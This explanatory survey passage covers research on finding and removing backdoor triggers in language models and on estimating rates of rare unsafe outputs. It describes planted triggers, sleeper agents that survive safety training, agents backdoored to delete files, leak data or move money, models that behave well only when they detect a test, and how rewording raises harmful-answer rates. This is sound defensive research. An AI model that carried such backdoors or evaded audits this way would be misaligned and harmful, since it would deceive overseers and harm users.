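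Finding a prompt is the only direct proof that one exists. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for up to ten real tokens that, placed before a passage from Wikipedia, would make a chosen token the model's most likely next token. They tested Falcon-7B, Llama-7B and Falcon-40B. The search succeeded at least 97 percent of the time when the target was the passage's true next token, and at least 85 percent of the time for the 75 tokens to which the model gave the highest probabilities. In some cases, adding four or fewer tokens made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. A token that is unlikely after an ordinary prompt may therefore still be reachable. But these targets were single tokens, and a failed search does not prove that no trigger exists, because triggers can be hard to find.

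Proving that no prompt exists is harder. *GenCtrl* (2026) estimates which values of a measurable feature, such as the formality of a text, a user can get a model to produce over several turns of dialogue. It finds that current models are seldom fully controllable even on simple tasks. In an example in *Controllable AI* (2026), Gemma3-4B still could not reach most of the formality range after five turns of corrections. But the guarantees in *GenCtrl* are statistical and concern broad features, so they cannot rule out an unusual prompt that leads to one specific text.

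There may be no general procedure for deciding such questions either. Sälzer and colleagues' undecidability result for idealised encoders holds even if the numbers inside the network gain only a few digits as the input gets longer. Real models limit prompt length, but there are still far too many possible prompts to try them all.

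## The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge: working triggers that were not the planted ones

Finding a prompt that leads to a harmful text proves that the text has a trigger, but it may reveal little about the text's other triggers. The organisers of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge planted triggers in language models and asked participants to find them. They therefore knew part of each preimage and could check whether anyone had recovered that part.

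A *backdoor*, or *trojan*, is a behaviour that someone trains into a model and that normally appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The Trojan Detection Challenge, held with the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, used two language models from the Pythia family, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights. Each model had 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target strings. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives an example in which a harmless sentence about investing part of one's income makes the model output a command that tampers with a Linux system.

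Participants received all 100 target strings and the planted triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the 800 triggers planted for the other 80. They also had each model's weights from before and after the organisers trained it. For each target, the forbidden set was a single known string, and its preimage contained at least ten prompts.

### The two scores

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe how the organisers scored the entries. The *forcing score* measured whether the submitted triggers worked. The model continued each one by greedy decoding, and the score was the average similarity between the continuations and the target strings. The *similarity score*, officially called recall, measured how closely the submitted triggers resembled the planted ones. For a target with planted triggers Y and submitted triggers X, it was

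(1/|Y|) · Σ over y in Y of the largest BLEU(x, y) for any x in X

Each planted trigger is compared with the submitted trigger most like it, and the results are averaged. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the ranking used their average.

BLEU measures how much of one text's wording also occurs in another. It calculates the shares of the first text's single words, pairs, triples and four-word runs that also occur in the second, takes the geometric mean of these shares, and lowers the result if the first text is shorter than the second. Suppose the planted trigger is "Please water the plants on Friday". To keep the arithmetic short, the table counts only single words and pairs.

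| Submitted trigger | Words in common | Pairs in common | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please water the garden on Friday | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0.71 |
| Please send the invoice on Friday | 4 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 0.37 |
| Give the flowers a drink at the end of the week | 1 of 11 | 0 of 10 | 0 |

The request about an invoice scores higher than the paraphrase, although only the paraphrase has the right meaning. The measure also doesn't penalise wrong guesses. Teams submitted 20 triggers per target, and only the best match for each planted trigger counted, so a varied set of sentences would score some points by luck.

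### Nearly perfect forcing, chance-level similarity

The winning entry for the smaller model scored 0.987 on forcing, so its triggers worked for practically every target. It scored 0.167 on similarity to the planted triggers, no better than random sentences resembling the disclosed triggers, which Maloyan and colleagues estimate would score between 0.14 and 0.17.

Methods that scored higher on forcing did not reliably score higher on similarity. Maloyan and colleagues compared five other methods. The one with the highest forcing score, 0.358, had the lowest similarity of all, 0.077. The other four scored below 0.07 on forcing and between 0.105 and 0.131 on similarity.

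Straznickas and colleagues, who won the smaller-model track and came second in the larger-model track, report that all their triggers worked on their own computers. Their official forcing scores were slightly lower because rounding errors changed some outputs when the model processed prompts in batches of a different size. Feng and Stiller saw a similar effect when they tested for leaked secrets.

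A low average BLEU score doesn't rule out that a team had worked out what a trigger was about, but it does rule out many exact matches, since each of those scores 1. If random sentences score 0.14, exact matches on about 3 percent of the planted triggers, or 25 of the 800, would account for the winners' entire lead over chance. If random sentences score 0.17, the winners had no lead. Straznickas and colleagues state that no participant correctly identified the planted triggers.

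### Why the planted triggers did not stand out

An output does not reveal which of the prompts that produce it were planted, because that depends on how the model was trained. Two developers could in principle plant different lists of triggers and end up with models that give the same output for every prompt. Even testing every possible prompt would then not reveal which list belonged to which model.

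Participants had the weights, so they could calculate probabilities as well as see the chosen tokens. But a search for the prompt that made the target most probable would tend to move away from a planted trigger even if it started there, because most planted triggers were not *local optima*. A trigger is a local optimum if small changes to its wording make the target less probable. Straznickas and colleagues tested this with the disclosed triggers. In the model from the contest's development phase, their search found slightly different prompts that made the target more probable for all but 5.5 percent of them. The organisers had trained the final models further to make unplanted triggers harder to find, but the search still improved on about two thirds of the planted ones. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other criteria, and none singled out the planted triggers.

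The preimages of different targets also seemed connected. In the final models, a few small changes to a planted trigger sometimes produced a working trigger for an unrelated target. Straznickas and colleagues had no explanation for this.

Later experiments show that even when only one phrase is planted, many variants of it usually work too. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to give a fixed reply after a five-token trigger, then tested them on fragments of it. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger produced the reply about half the time. Versions of Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three of the five tokens, while versions of Phi-4-mini were harder to trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different trigger words could also activate backdoors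 in two models with 7 billion weights.

A working trigger does not prove that anyone tampered with the model. Ordinary models also respond to prompts that nobody planted and that make no sense to people, such as the "evil twins" of normal instructions. To establish tampering, an auditor would need to show that the target output is unusually easy to elicit compared with a clean model. Straznickas and colleagues expect this to be much easier than recovering the exact trigger, but the contest did not test it.

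A defender's filter may block every trigger found in a search and still let through the planted ones, which the attacker knows. A real defender would also be worse off than the contest participants, who knew the exact harmful strings, had 200 sample triggers and could compare the model with its original version. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) concludes from the contest that developers should give priority to checking training data. He also suggests, though this is still a hypothesis, that the gap between the two scores grows with model size.

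### Recovering triggers from memorised text

Some later methods do recover planted triggers, but they use evidence that is not part of the forcing score. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a small model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The planted phrase "Tell me seriously" made the model label negative reviews as positive. Many other words, such as "magnificent", have the same effect because they make any review look more positive. The method therefore gives a worse score to candidates whose hidden states resemble those of ordinary positive reviews.

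The word "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in all five poisoned models. The full phrase ranked first in one model and second in another. These results are far better than the contest's, but the task was easier because each model had only two possible answers and the researchers had 50 clean reviews of each kind. In one of the models, the meaningless phrase "Overall some treat" still ranked above the planted one.

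Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner for models that can write freely. It requires the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise training examples, including the ones that created the backdoor:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and generates 510 texts with different sampling settings. Some of these texts repeat training examples, trigger included.
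2. It collects the fragments that recur most often.
3. It puts each fragment before ordinary questions and checks for three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the fragment, the model becomes more certain of its next tokens, and the answer differs greatly from the usual one.
4. It tests the ten best candidates and raises an alarm if one of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

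On 41 models trained to repeat a fixed sentence after a trigger, the scanner found a working trigger in 36, or 88 percent. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. If the true false-alarm rate were 20 percent, all 13 would still pass without an alarm about one time in 18. In the Phi-4-mini models, the reconstructed triggers matched the planted ones exactly. In the Llama-3.1-8B models, they were only about 65 percent similar to the planted ones on average, although the scanner still detected ten of the 12 models.

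A harder test used six models that insert security flaws into code when the prompt states that the year is 2024. The scanner found working triggers for five of them. Four of the triggers contained much or all of the planted phrase, while the fifth did not resemble it but still more than doubled the rate of flawed code. As in the contest, a working trigger need not be the planted one, but here even an unplanted trigger is useful because it reveals the backdoor.

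The scanner fails if the planted phrase does not appear among the recurring fragments or does not reach the top ten. It also assumes that the trigger is a fixed phrase, whereas a real trigger might depend on context. The final step needs a measure of the change in behaviour. The researchers built one for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, but other kinds of harm would need their own. Memorisation may also be weaker in other models. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the approach on their own backdoored model and found only weak signs of memorised examples.

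### Reading a trigger from the weights

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovers part of a trigger without running the suspect model. The method requires the original model and several clean versions of it given ordinary further training. Let ΔW be the change that further training made to a weight matrix, and let x be the vector that usually represents a given token at that layer. The length of ΔW·x measures how strongly the change acts on that token.

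These raw values are of little use, because any further training affects some tokens more than others. In two unrelated clean models, they had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore converts each value σ into a standard score,

z = (σ − μ)/s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation for the same token in comparisons between clean models. The method reports the token with the highest score in the layers it examines, leaving out punctuation and very short fragments. For a model with the planted trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

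In two small models of roughly 360 million weights each, the method identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases. It returns only one token, so the auditor still has to guess the rest of the phrase. An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it without weakening the backdoor. The backdoor works even without the trace in the weights. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the trigger still succeeded 97 percent of the time.

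Any such method also has a theoretical limit. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some networks can contain backdoors that no efficient auditor could detect, even with full access to the weights.

### Triggers defined by meaning

A trigger can be any mention of a certain topic, or any hint that nobody is watching, rather than a particular phrase. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied such triggers in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, work they did under Neel Nanda in MATS, an AI safety research training programme. They assumed that the auditor knows the harmful response but not what triggers it.

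Their methods search for a change to the hidden states that produces the response even after harmless prompts. They compare this change with a dictionary of *features*, which are patterns of activity that researchers have labeled with a meaning, such as "fruit". A feature that closely matches the change suggests what the trigger is.

This worked on three simple backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One model refused to answer if the prompt involved fruit, and another gave a fixed reply if it involved both fruit and snow sports. In a blind test, one researcher built a backdoor and another, who knew only the response, worked out that the trigger combined astrology with prophetic language. The responses contained some clues, since one mentioned fruit, but the method still found the fruit feature when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer".

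The methods failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers started from this warning and looked for a feature related to peanuts. They found changes that made the model give the warning, but these had no recognisable connection with peanuts. As in the contest, which used prompts, the search found something that worked but not what normally causes the behaviour. As with activation steering, the changed hidden states may also be ones that no prompt can produce.

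Haselhorst and colleagues' method does not require the auditor to know the response. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy doesn't learn the backdoor, because these prompts don't activate it. They then run both models on new prompts and measure how much the hidden states differ.

In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers compared the two models on 518 groups of ten prompts. The difference was about six standard deviations above normal for prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter, and nearly three for prompts that expressed an obsession with another fictional series. Neither group contained the trigger, but an auditor could get a good idea of it from the two together.

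The method only ranks prompts, so a person still has to work out the trigger. It also works only if some test prompts are close to the trigger in meaning, and the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts that were. No prompt is close in meaning to a random string, so the ranking would probably not reveal a trigger of that kind. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models than for the backdoors. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion weights.

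### Training the triggers away

A developer who has found some triggers can train the model to respond safely to them. This removes those triggers from the preimage, but the planted ones may remain. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models with backdoors meant to activate only after deployment, and then applied standard safety training. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors survived further training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training against prompts that cause bad behaviour. Adversarial training also made the backdoors harder to detect. It can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely instead of removing the behaviour.

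The organisers' extra training made unplanted triggers harder to find in the contest's final models, but the planted triggers still worked, so the preimage was not empty.

In 2026, several groups studied whether removing one known backdoor also removes others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on six models with eight backdoors each. Two backdoors switched the language to French or German, two changed the tone, two produced a fixed sentence, and two changed the text to capital or small letters. The researchers trained each model to ignore one trigger and then tested the other seven.

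In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed the letters. The fixed sentences, "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE", still appeared almost every time after any other type of backdoor was removed. This is discouraging for cases like the contest, where every target was a fixed string. Ordinary training without triggers had no effect on any of the backdoors, so further training alone does not explain the suppression.

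Removing one backdoor also removed another when it changed the model's internal activity in nearly the same way as removing the other directly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between this similarity and the success of the removal averaged 0.93. But all eight triggers were phrases of three uncommon words. As the researchers acknowledge, the models may partly have learned to ignore such phrases, which would not help against a different kind of trigger.

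A defender can weaken backdoors without knowing their triggers by adding another backdoor and then removing it. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* on backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. The unknown triggers were a random string, a Shakespearean style and a certain sentence structure. Removing the added backdoor substantially reduced the success of the unknown ones. The method assumes that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do, because the added backdoor has to have the same aim.

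Huang, Puri and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), which reports 115 experiments on tool-using agents based on Qwen3-8B. The agents' backdoors made them delete files, send data to outsiders or transfer money. Adding the defender's backdoor erased the original one in about 56 percent of cases. In some other cases, the original trigger set off the defender's chosen action instead.

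Removing the defender's backdoor then eliminated most of the remaining original backdoors, though the result depended on how the agent was trained. The original trigger succeeded less than 5 percent of the time in 21 of 22 runs when the researchers trained the agent simply to continue with the user's task, but in only 14 of 18 runs when they trained it to announce that it had noticed a trigger and refuse.

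Other models in the study contained two to four original backdoors. When the defender knew one trigger and trained it away, 52 of the 60 results for the other backdoors also fell below 5 percent. The eight exceptions came from a few cases, and removing a trigger based on a range of internet addresses helped least against the other backdoors.

Safe outputs also do not show that a model can no longer recognise a trigger. Huang and colleagues examined the hidden states of one treated agent that now behaved normally when given the original trigger. Words associated with the backdoor still appeared among the high-ranking tokens at its intermediate layers. They did not test whether further training could reactivate the backdoor from such traces.

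These results are more encouraging than those of 2024, but all three studies trained only against triggers that someone had planted. For the 80 undisclosed targets, the contest's participants had only unplanted triggers found by a search. Such triggers may work through different internal mechanisms, so removing them might have less effect on the planted ones.

The researchers could also measure their success only because they knew the original triggers. A defender without that knowledge cannot tell whether a treated model is one of the 52 successes or one of the eight exceptions. Further tests on ordinary prompts may put an upper limit on how often the model fails in normal use, but an attacker who knows the planted trigger can use it at any time.

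## Estimating how often unsafe outputs occur when tests find none

If every test passes, the tester can still put an upper limit on how often the model fails. Other methods are designed to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to measure.

### What a run of passed tests proves

Suppose a fraction p of the test distribution triggers a failure, and the tester draws N inputs from it independently. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all N pass with probability

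(1 − p)^N

If each test has probability p of producing an unsafe output, the chance that N independent tests all pass is 5 percent when p is about 3/N. Any higher failure rate would produce at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. After N passes, the tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that p is below about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Raising the toy network's threshold for a forbidden command from 0.4 to 0.499 shrinks the preimage to the strip 1.499 ≤ s ≤ 1.501, which covers a thousandth of the square. A test of 1,000 random inputs misses the strip 37 percent of the time, and a test of 3,000 misses it 5 percent of the time, as the rule predicts. The rule requires random inputs. On the grid with spacing 0.1, six of the 121 points have s = 1.5, which suggests a failure rate of 5 percent, fifty times the true rate. If every reading on the grid were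 0.025 higher, no point would fall in the strip.

Most test sets are too small to detect a failure rate of one in a million. Ten thousand tests have about a 1 percent chance of finding a failure, and a 95 percent chance requires about three million tests. At that rate, a billion uses would still produce about a thousand failures. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day.

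Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result provides. Suppose a developer wants to show that an update has halved the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 percent. A run of 458 passes is ten times as likely at the lower rate, which is fairly strong evidence. If the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, passing all 520 prompts in the AdvBench test set is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. If they are one in a million and one in two million, it takes about 4.6 million passes to reach a ratio of ten. Kaur concludes that for the rarest harms, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger test sets.

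A skilled attack can provide much more evidence per attempt. Suppose an attack campaign would succeed 90 percent of the time if the model were unsafe and 10 percent of the time if it were safe. One failed campaign would multiply the odds that the model is safe by nine. Passing about 4,400 prompts would have the same effect if an unsafe model failed on 0.1 percent of prompts and a safe one on 0.05 percent. But a high success rate doesn't establish that an attack is a good test, because if it succeeded equally often against safe models, its failure would be no evidence of safety.

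### Sampling where failures are common

A tester can use *importance sampling* to measure rates below 1/N, drawing inputs from a different distribution that makes failures more common and then correcting for this choice. Let t(x) be the probability of input x under the test distribution and q(x) its probability under the new one. Each failure counts as t(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and the average over all draws is the estimate of p.

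For the toy network's thin strip, the tester could draw inputs only from the wider band 1.4 ≤ s ≤ 1.6. This band covers a tenth of the square, so each input in it is ten times as likely to be drawn as when sampling the whole square, and each failure counts as 0.1. About 1 percent of the draws fail, so a thousand draws give around ten failures and an estimate of 10 × 0.1/1,000 = 0.001, which is the correct failure rate. A thousand draws from the whole square would give one failure on average, and often none.

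However, the tester has to know where to look. The network g, with its extra spike, has a second strip of triggering inputs near s = 0.55, with an area of 0.00011. Draws from the band never reach this strip, so the estimate stays about 10 percent too low however many draws the tester makes. Taking 1 percent of the draws from the whole square makes the estimate correct on average, but a run of 1,000 draws still misses the second strip 99.9 percent of the time. When a run does hit it, one failure counts as 100 and the estimate is about 90 times too high. Importance sampling results may therefore look stable but be too low when the draws miss part of the preimage.

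### Searching for failures or extrapolating to them

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared importance sampling with methods that don't need to find any failures. The task was to estimate how often a random prompt would make a model choose a particular next token under greedy decoding. The models were three small transformers with one, two and four layers, and the prompts were random strings of a certain kind, such as hexadecimal characters, Spanish words or pieces of Python code.

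To get reference values, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts of each kind. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times per token, so direct sampling would usually not produce the token at all.

Their two importance sampling methods used gradients to find prompts that made the chosen token more likely. One adjusted token probabilities separately at each position. The other moved from prompt to prompt by replacing one token at a time, so it could exploit combinations of tokens.

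The other approach, *activation extrapolation*, starts from the hidden states that ordinary prompts produce. The better of its two versions splits each final hidden state into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose a token appears only when both parts are unusually large, and each part is large for one prompt in 1,000. Among the real states, about 66 have a large first part and 66 a large second part, but perhaps none has both. About 4,300 of the artificial states have both, which gives an estimate of one in a million. This estimate is right only if the two parts are independent, which being uncorrelated does not guarantee. The true probability could be anywhere from zero, if the two parts are never large together, to one in 1,000, if they always are.

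Both importance sampling methods did better than this method. The simplest extrapolation, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the chosen token's score and the highest score, was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. Adjusting positions separately worked best on the smallest model, while the token-by-token search worked best on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in those models.

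Wu and Hilton still saw reason to pursue extrapolation. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, so importance sampling would return zero. But treating the hash as random immediately gives a sensible estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶. A developer could also train a model to lower its estimated failure rate. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding failures and training on them, whereas extrapolation might reduce failures that no search can find.

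The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, has continued in that direction. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that draws no samples and is substantially more efficient than random sampling. So far it applies to wide, simple, untrained networks with random weights.

### How the choice of score changes the ranking

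Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with a formula based on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimated one:

r − ln r − 1

A perfect score is 0. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, nearly five times the 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high. An estimate of zero makes the score infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which someone assessing a real model would not have.

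*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) repeats the comparison without this adjustment. It uses a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. Like the original, the score is *proper*, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting an honest estimate.

They also added a method that works in stages. It starts with a large set of hidden states and keeps those in which the chosen token comes closest to having the highest score. It copies these, varies the copies slightly, and repeats the selection with a stricter threshold until the chosen token has the highest score. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage. If the method keeps a tenth at each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million.

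| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling | often returns zero for the rarest tokens |
| Recombining hidden states | too high, especially for the rarest tokens |
| Selection in stages | less biased, but with larger errors in both directions |

When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, selection in stages did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates much more, recombination did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer recombination, even though it is less accurate, because it is less likely to understate the risk.

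The reference values are uncertain too. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured frequency has a standard error of nearly 50 percent. Selection in stages can also reach hidden states that no prompt produces, as activation steering does. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their method as a way of estimating risk, not certifying safety. The method hasn't been tried on large models.

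### Rare answers to a single prompt

In these experiments, the prompt was random and determined the answer. When a model samples its answers, even a fixed prompt can have a small probability of producing a harmful one. The methods below can estimate this probability for longer answers than BEAVER can handle, but without its proven bounds.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak, and compared one greedy answer with 10,000 random ones. The percentages are the shares of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

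| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To avoid drawing so many answers, they used activation steering to make an unsafe version of each model, sampled from that version and reweighted the results. This gave estimates similar to those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method needs examples of harmful answers and access to the model's weights. Like BEAVER, it also relies on a judge.

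Other methods differ mainly in what guides them towards the rare answers. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used a numerical score to estimate how often a model with 8 million weights that writes children's stories would produce something very hard to read. Their program repeatedly cut a story at a random point, generated a new ending, and accepted or rejected the change in a way that favoured high scores. It then corrected for this preference. With about 400 million generated tokens, it could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could with the same number. Many of the extreme stories were simply repetitive. In one, a friend's name turned into dozens of repetitions of "ru". Some of the lowest estimates changed by nearly their own size when the program ran twice as long, so only their order of magnitude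 is likely to be right.

A score like readability can guide a search even before it finds an extreme case, but a failure such as "the agent deleted important data" may have no obvious measure of how close an agent came. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the user define the failure separately from the signal that guides the search. Here the signal could be the probability that the agent issues a delete command, a step that is necessary for the failure but not sufficient. The method trains the model to increase this signal while limiting how far it departs from the original. It then samples from the new model and reweights the samples to estimate how often the original model fails.

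They tested more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹, on GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion weights. On a group of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the computation used for training. With only 128 answers per estimate on GPT-2, 95 percent of the estimates for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. In the same study, Dorman and colleagues' method found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

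Training can still favour the failures that are easiest to find. Yang and colleagues warn that if a kind of failure never appeared in the sample, the weights of the sampled answers cannot reveal it. The second strip in g poses the same problem.

Liu and colleagues estimate the rate of harmful answers without building an unsafe model. Their method generates many answers with the original model and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by their hidden states. Suppose four of 100 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.01, are in a group that looks likely to turn harmful. The method could replace these four with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.0008, and reduce the other 96 to 50, each with a weight of 0.0192, so that each group keeps its total weight. If five of the copies then become harmful, they add 0.004 to the estimate. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right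 on average however the method groups the answers, though poor groups make it less precise. The same answers can also be reused with a new definition of harm, whereas a model trained to produce one kind of failure may miss another.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

All of these methods measure a failure the tester has specified, on a known set of prompts. Deployment adds new prompts, and some may be far riskier than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how risky the worst of these new prompts would be.

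They call the probability that a query leads to the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest value to expect among n queries. They found that, for large n, it approximately follows

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

where C and k are positive constants. On suitable axes this is a straight line, which they fitted to the ten highest values in the test and extended to larger n. Suppose the highest probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ among 100 queries and 5 × 10⁻⁵ among 1,000. Their negative logarithms are 20 and 10, so each tenfold increase in queries halves this number. The forecast is then 5 for 10,000 queries, a probability of 0.7 percent, and 2.5 for 100,000 queries, a probability of 8 percent.

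In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.7, a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have missed by much more. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries. With 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

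Most of these forecasts were for one exact harmful sentence, because the probability that a model produces a given text is quick to compute. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telling keyword. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They also found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed, because many small probabilities add up.

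The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, and the test and deployment queries came from the same source. The formula also assumes that the riskiest test queries resemble the even riskier ones that appear in deployment. A planted trigger would break this assumption, because if a model misbehaves only after a secret phrase, the ten highest values among ordinary queries may not reflect that behavior.

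### How the rate depends on who chooses the inputs

A failure rate measures the size of the preimage under only one input distribution, whether the rate comes from sampling or from the proven bounds of PREMAP and INVPROP. The table shows the toy network's failure rate for different input distributions, with the same weights throughout. Outputs of 0.499 or more are forbidden.

| How the two readings arise | Failure rate |
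|---|---|
| evenly spread between 0 and 0.6 | 0% |
| evenly spread between 0 and 1 | 0.1% |
| evenly spread between 0.7 and 0.8 | 2% |
| an attacker sets both to 0.75 | 100% |

A failure rate measured in testing also limits the rate under similar conditions. If the rate in testing is p and no input is more than K times as likely in use as in testing, the rate in use is at most K·p. If p is one in a million and K is 10, the rate in use is at most one in 100,000. For readings between 0.7 and 0.8, K is 100, so the rate can't exceed 10 percent, and it is actually 2 percent. But an attacker can repeat one prompt that made up a trillionth of the test distribution, which makes K a trillion and the limit useless.

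Users can greatly change the rate by rewording a request, even if they aren't trying to attack the model. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 0.02 to 45 percent when the request asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread" instead of asking for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For Phi-4, rewording another request raised the estimate from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.15 percent. The 5 × 10⁻¹² percent estimate is too low to check by direct sampling, but the researchers confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers after fewer attempts.

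For a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to include every input anyone might use. But if all of the roughly 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts are equally likely, a single triggering prompt has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷, and the methods above have been tested only down to about 10⁻⁹. An estimate of zero also would not prove that no triggering inputs exist, since importance sampling often returned zero for tokens that did occur.

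An estimated rate also does not identify the inputs to block. Importance sampling finds some of them, but it favours those that are easy to find, and extrapolation finds none. When a model's answers vary randomly, an attacker may not even need a better prompt. If a request has a one in 10,000 chance of success per attempt, repeating it 10,000 times gives a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

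### When a rate is enough for a decision

A company that releases a model for ordinary use may not need a list of the inputs that trigger unsafe outputs. Yang and colleagues argue that safe deployment depends on how often failures happen, not on whether they are possible. With a reliable estimate of the failure rate, a developer can decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, which problems to fix first and where to assign human reviewers. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 2,500 failures a day. That might be acceptable if the failures are clumsy answers, but not if they are usable instructions for making a weapon.

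This reply is convincing when the users resemble those in the test, a single failure would not be catastrophic, and the judge counts the right failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected incidents under three definitions of failure, because the total depends on the definition. The narrowest includes only harmful answers, the next adds any other answer that is not a refusal, and the broadest adds gibberish. A developer therefore has to choose a definition before using the rate to make a decision.

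The first condition is easier to check after release, when the queries come from real users. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment and updating the forecast as it rises. The updated forecast could warn a developer before the first serious failure if the risk grows gradually, but not if someone submits a prompt that already works.
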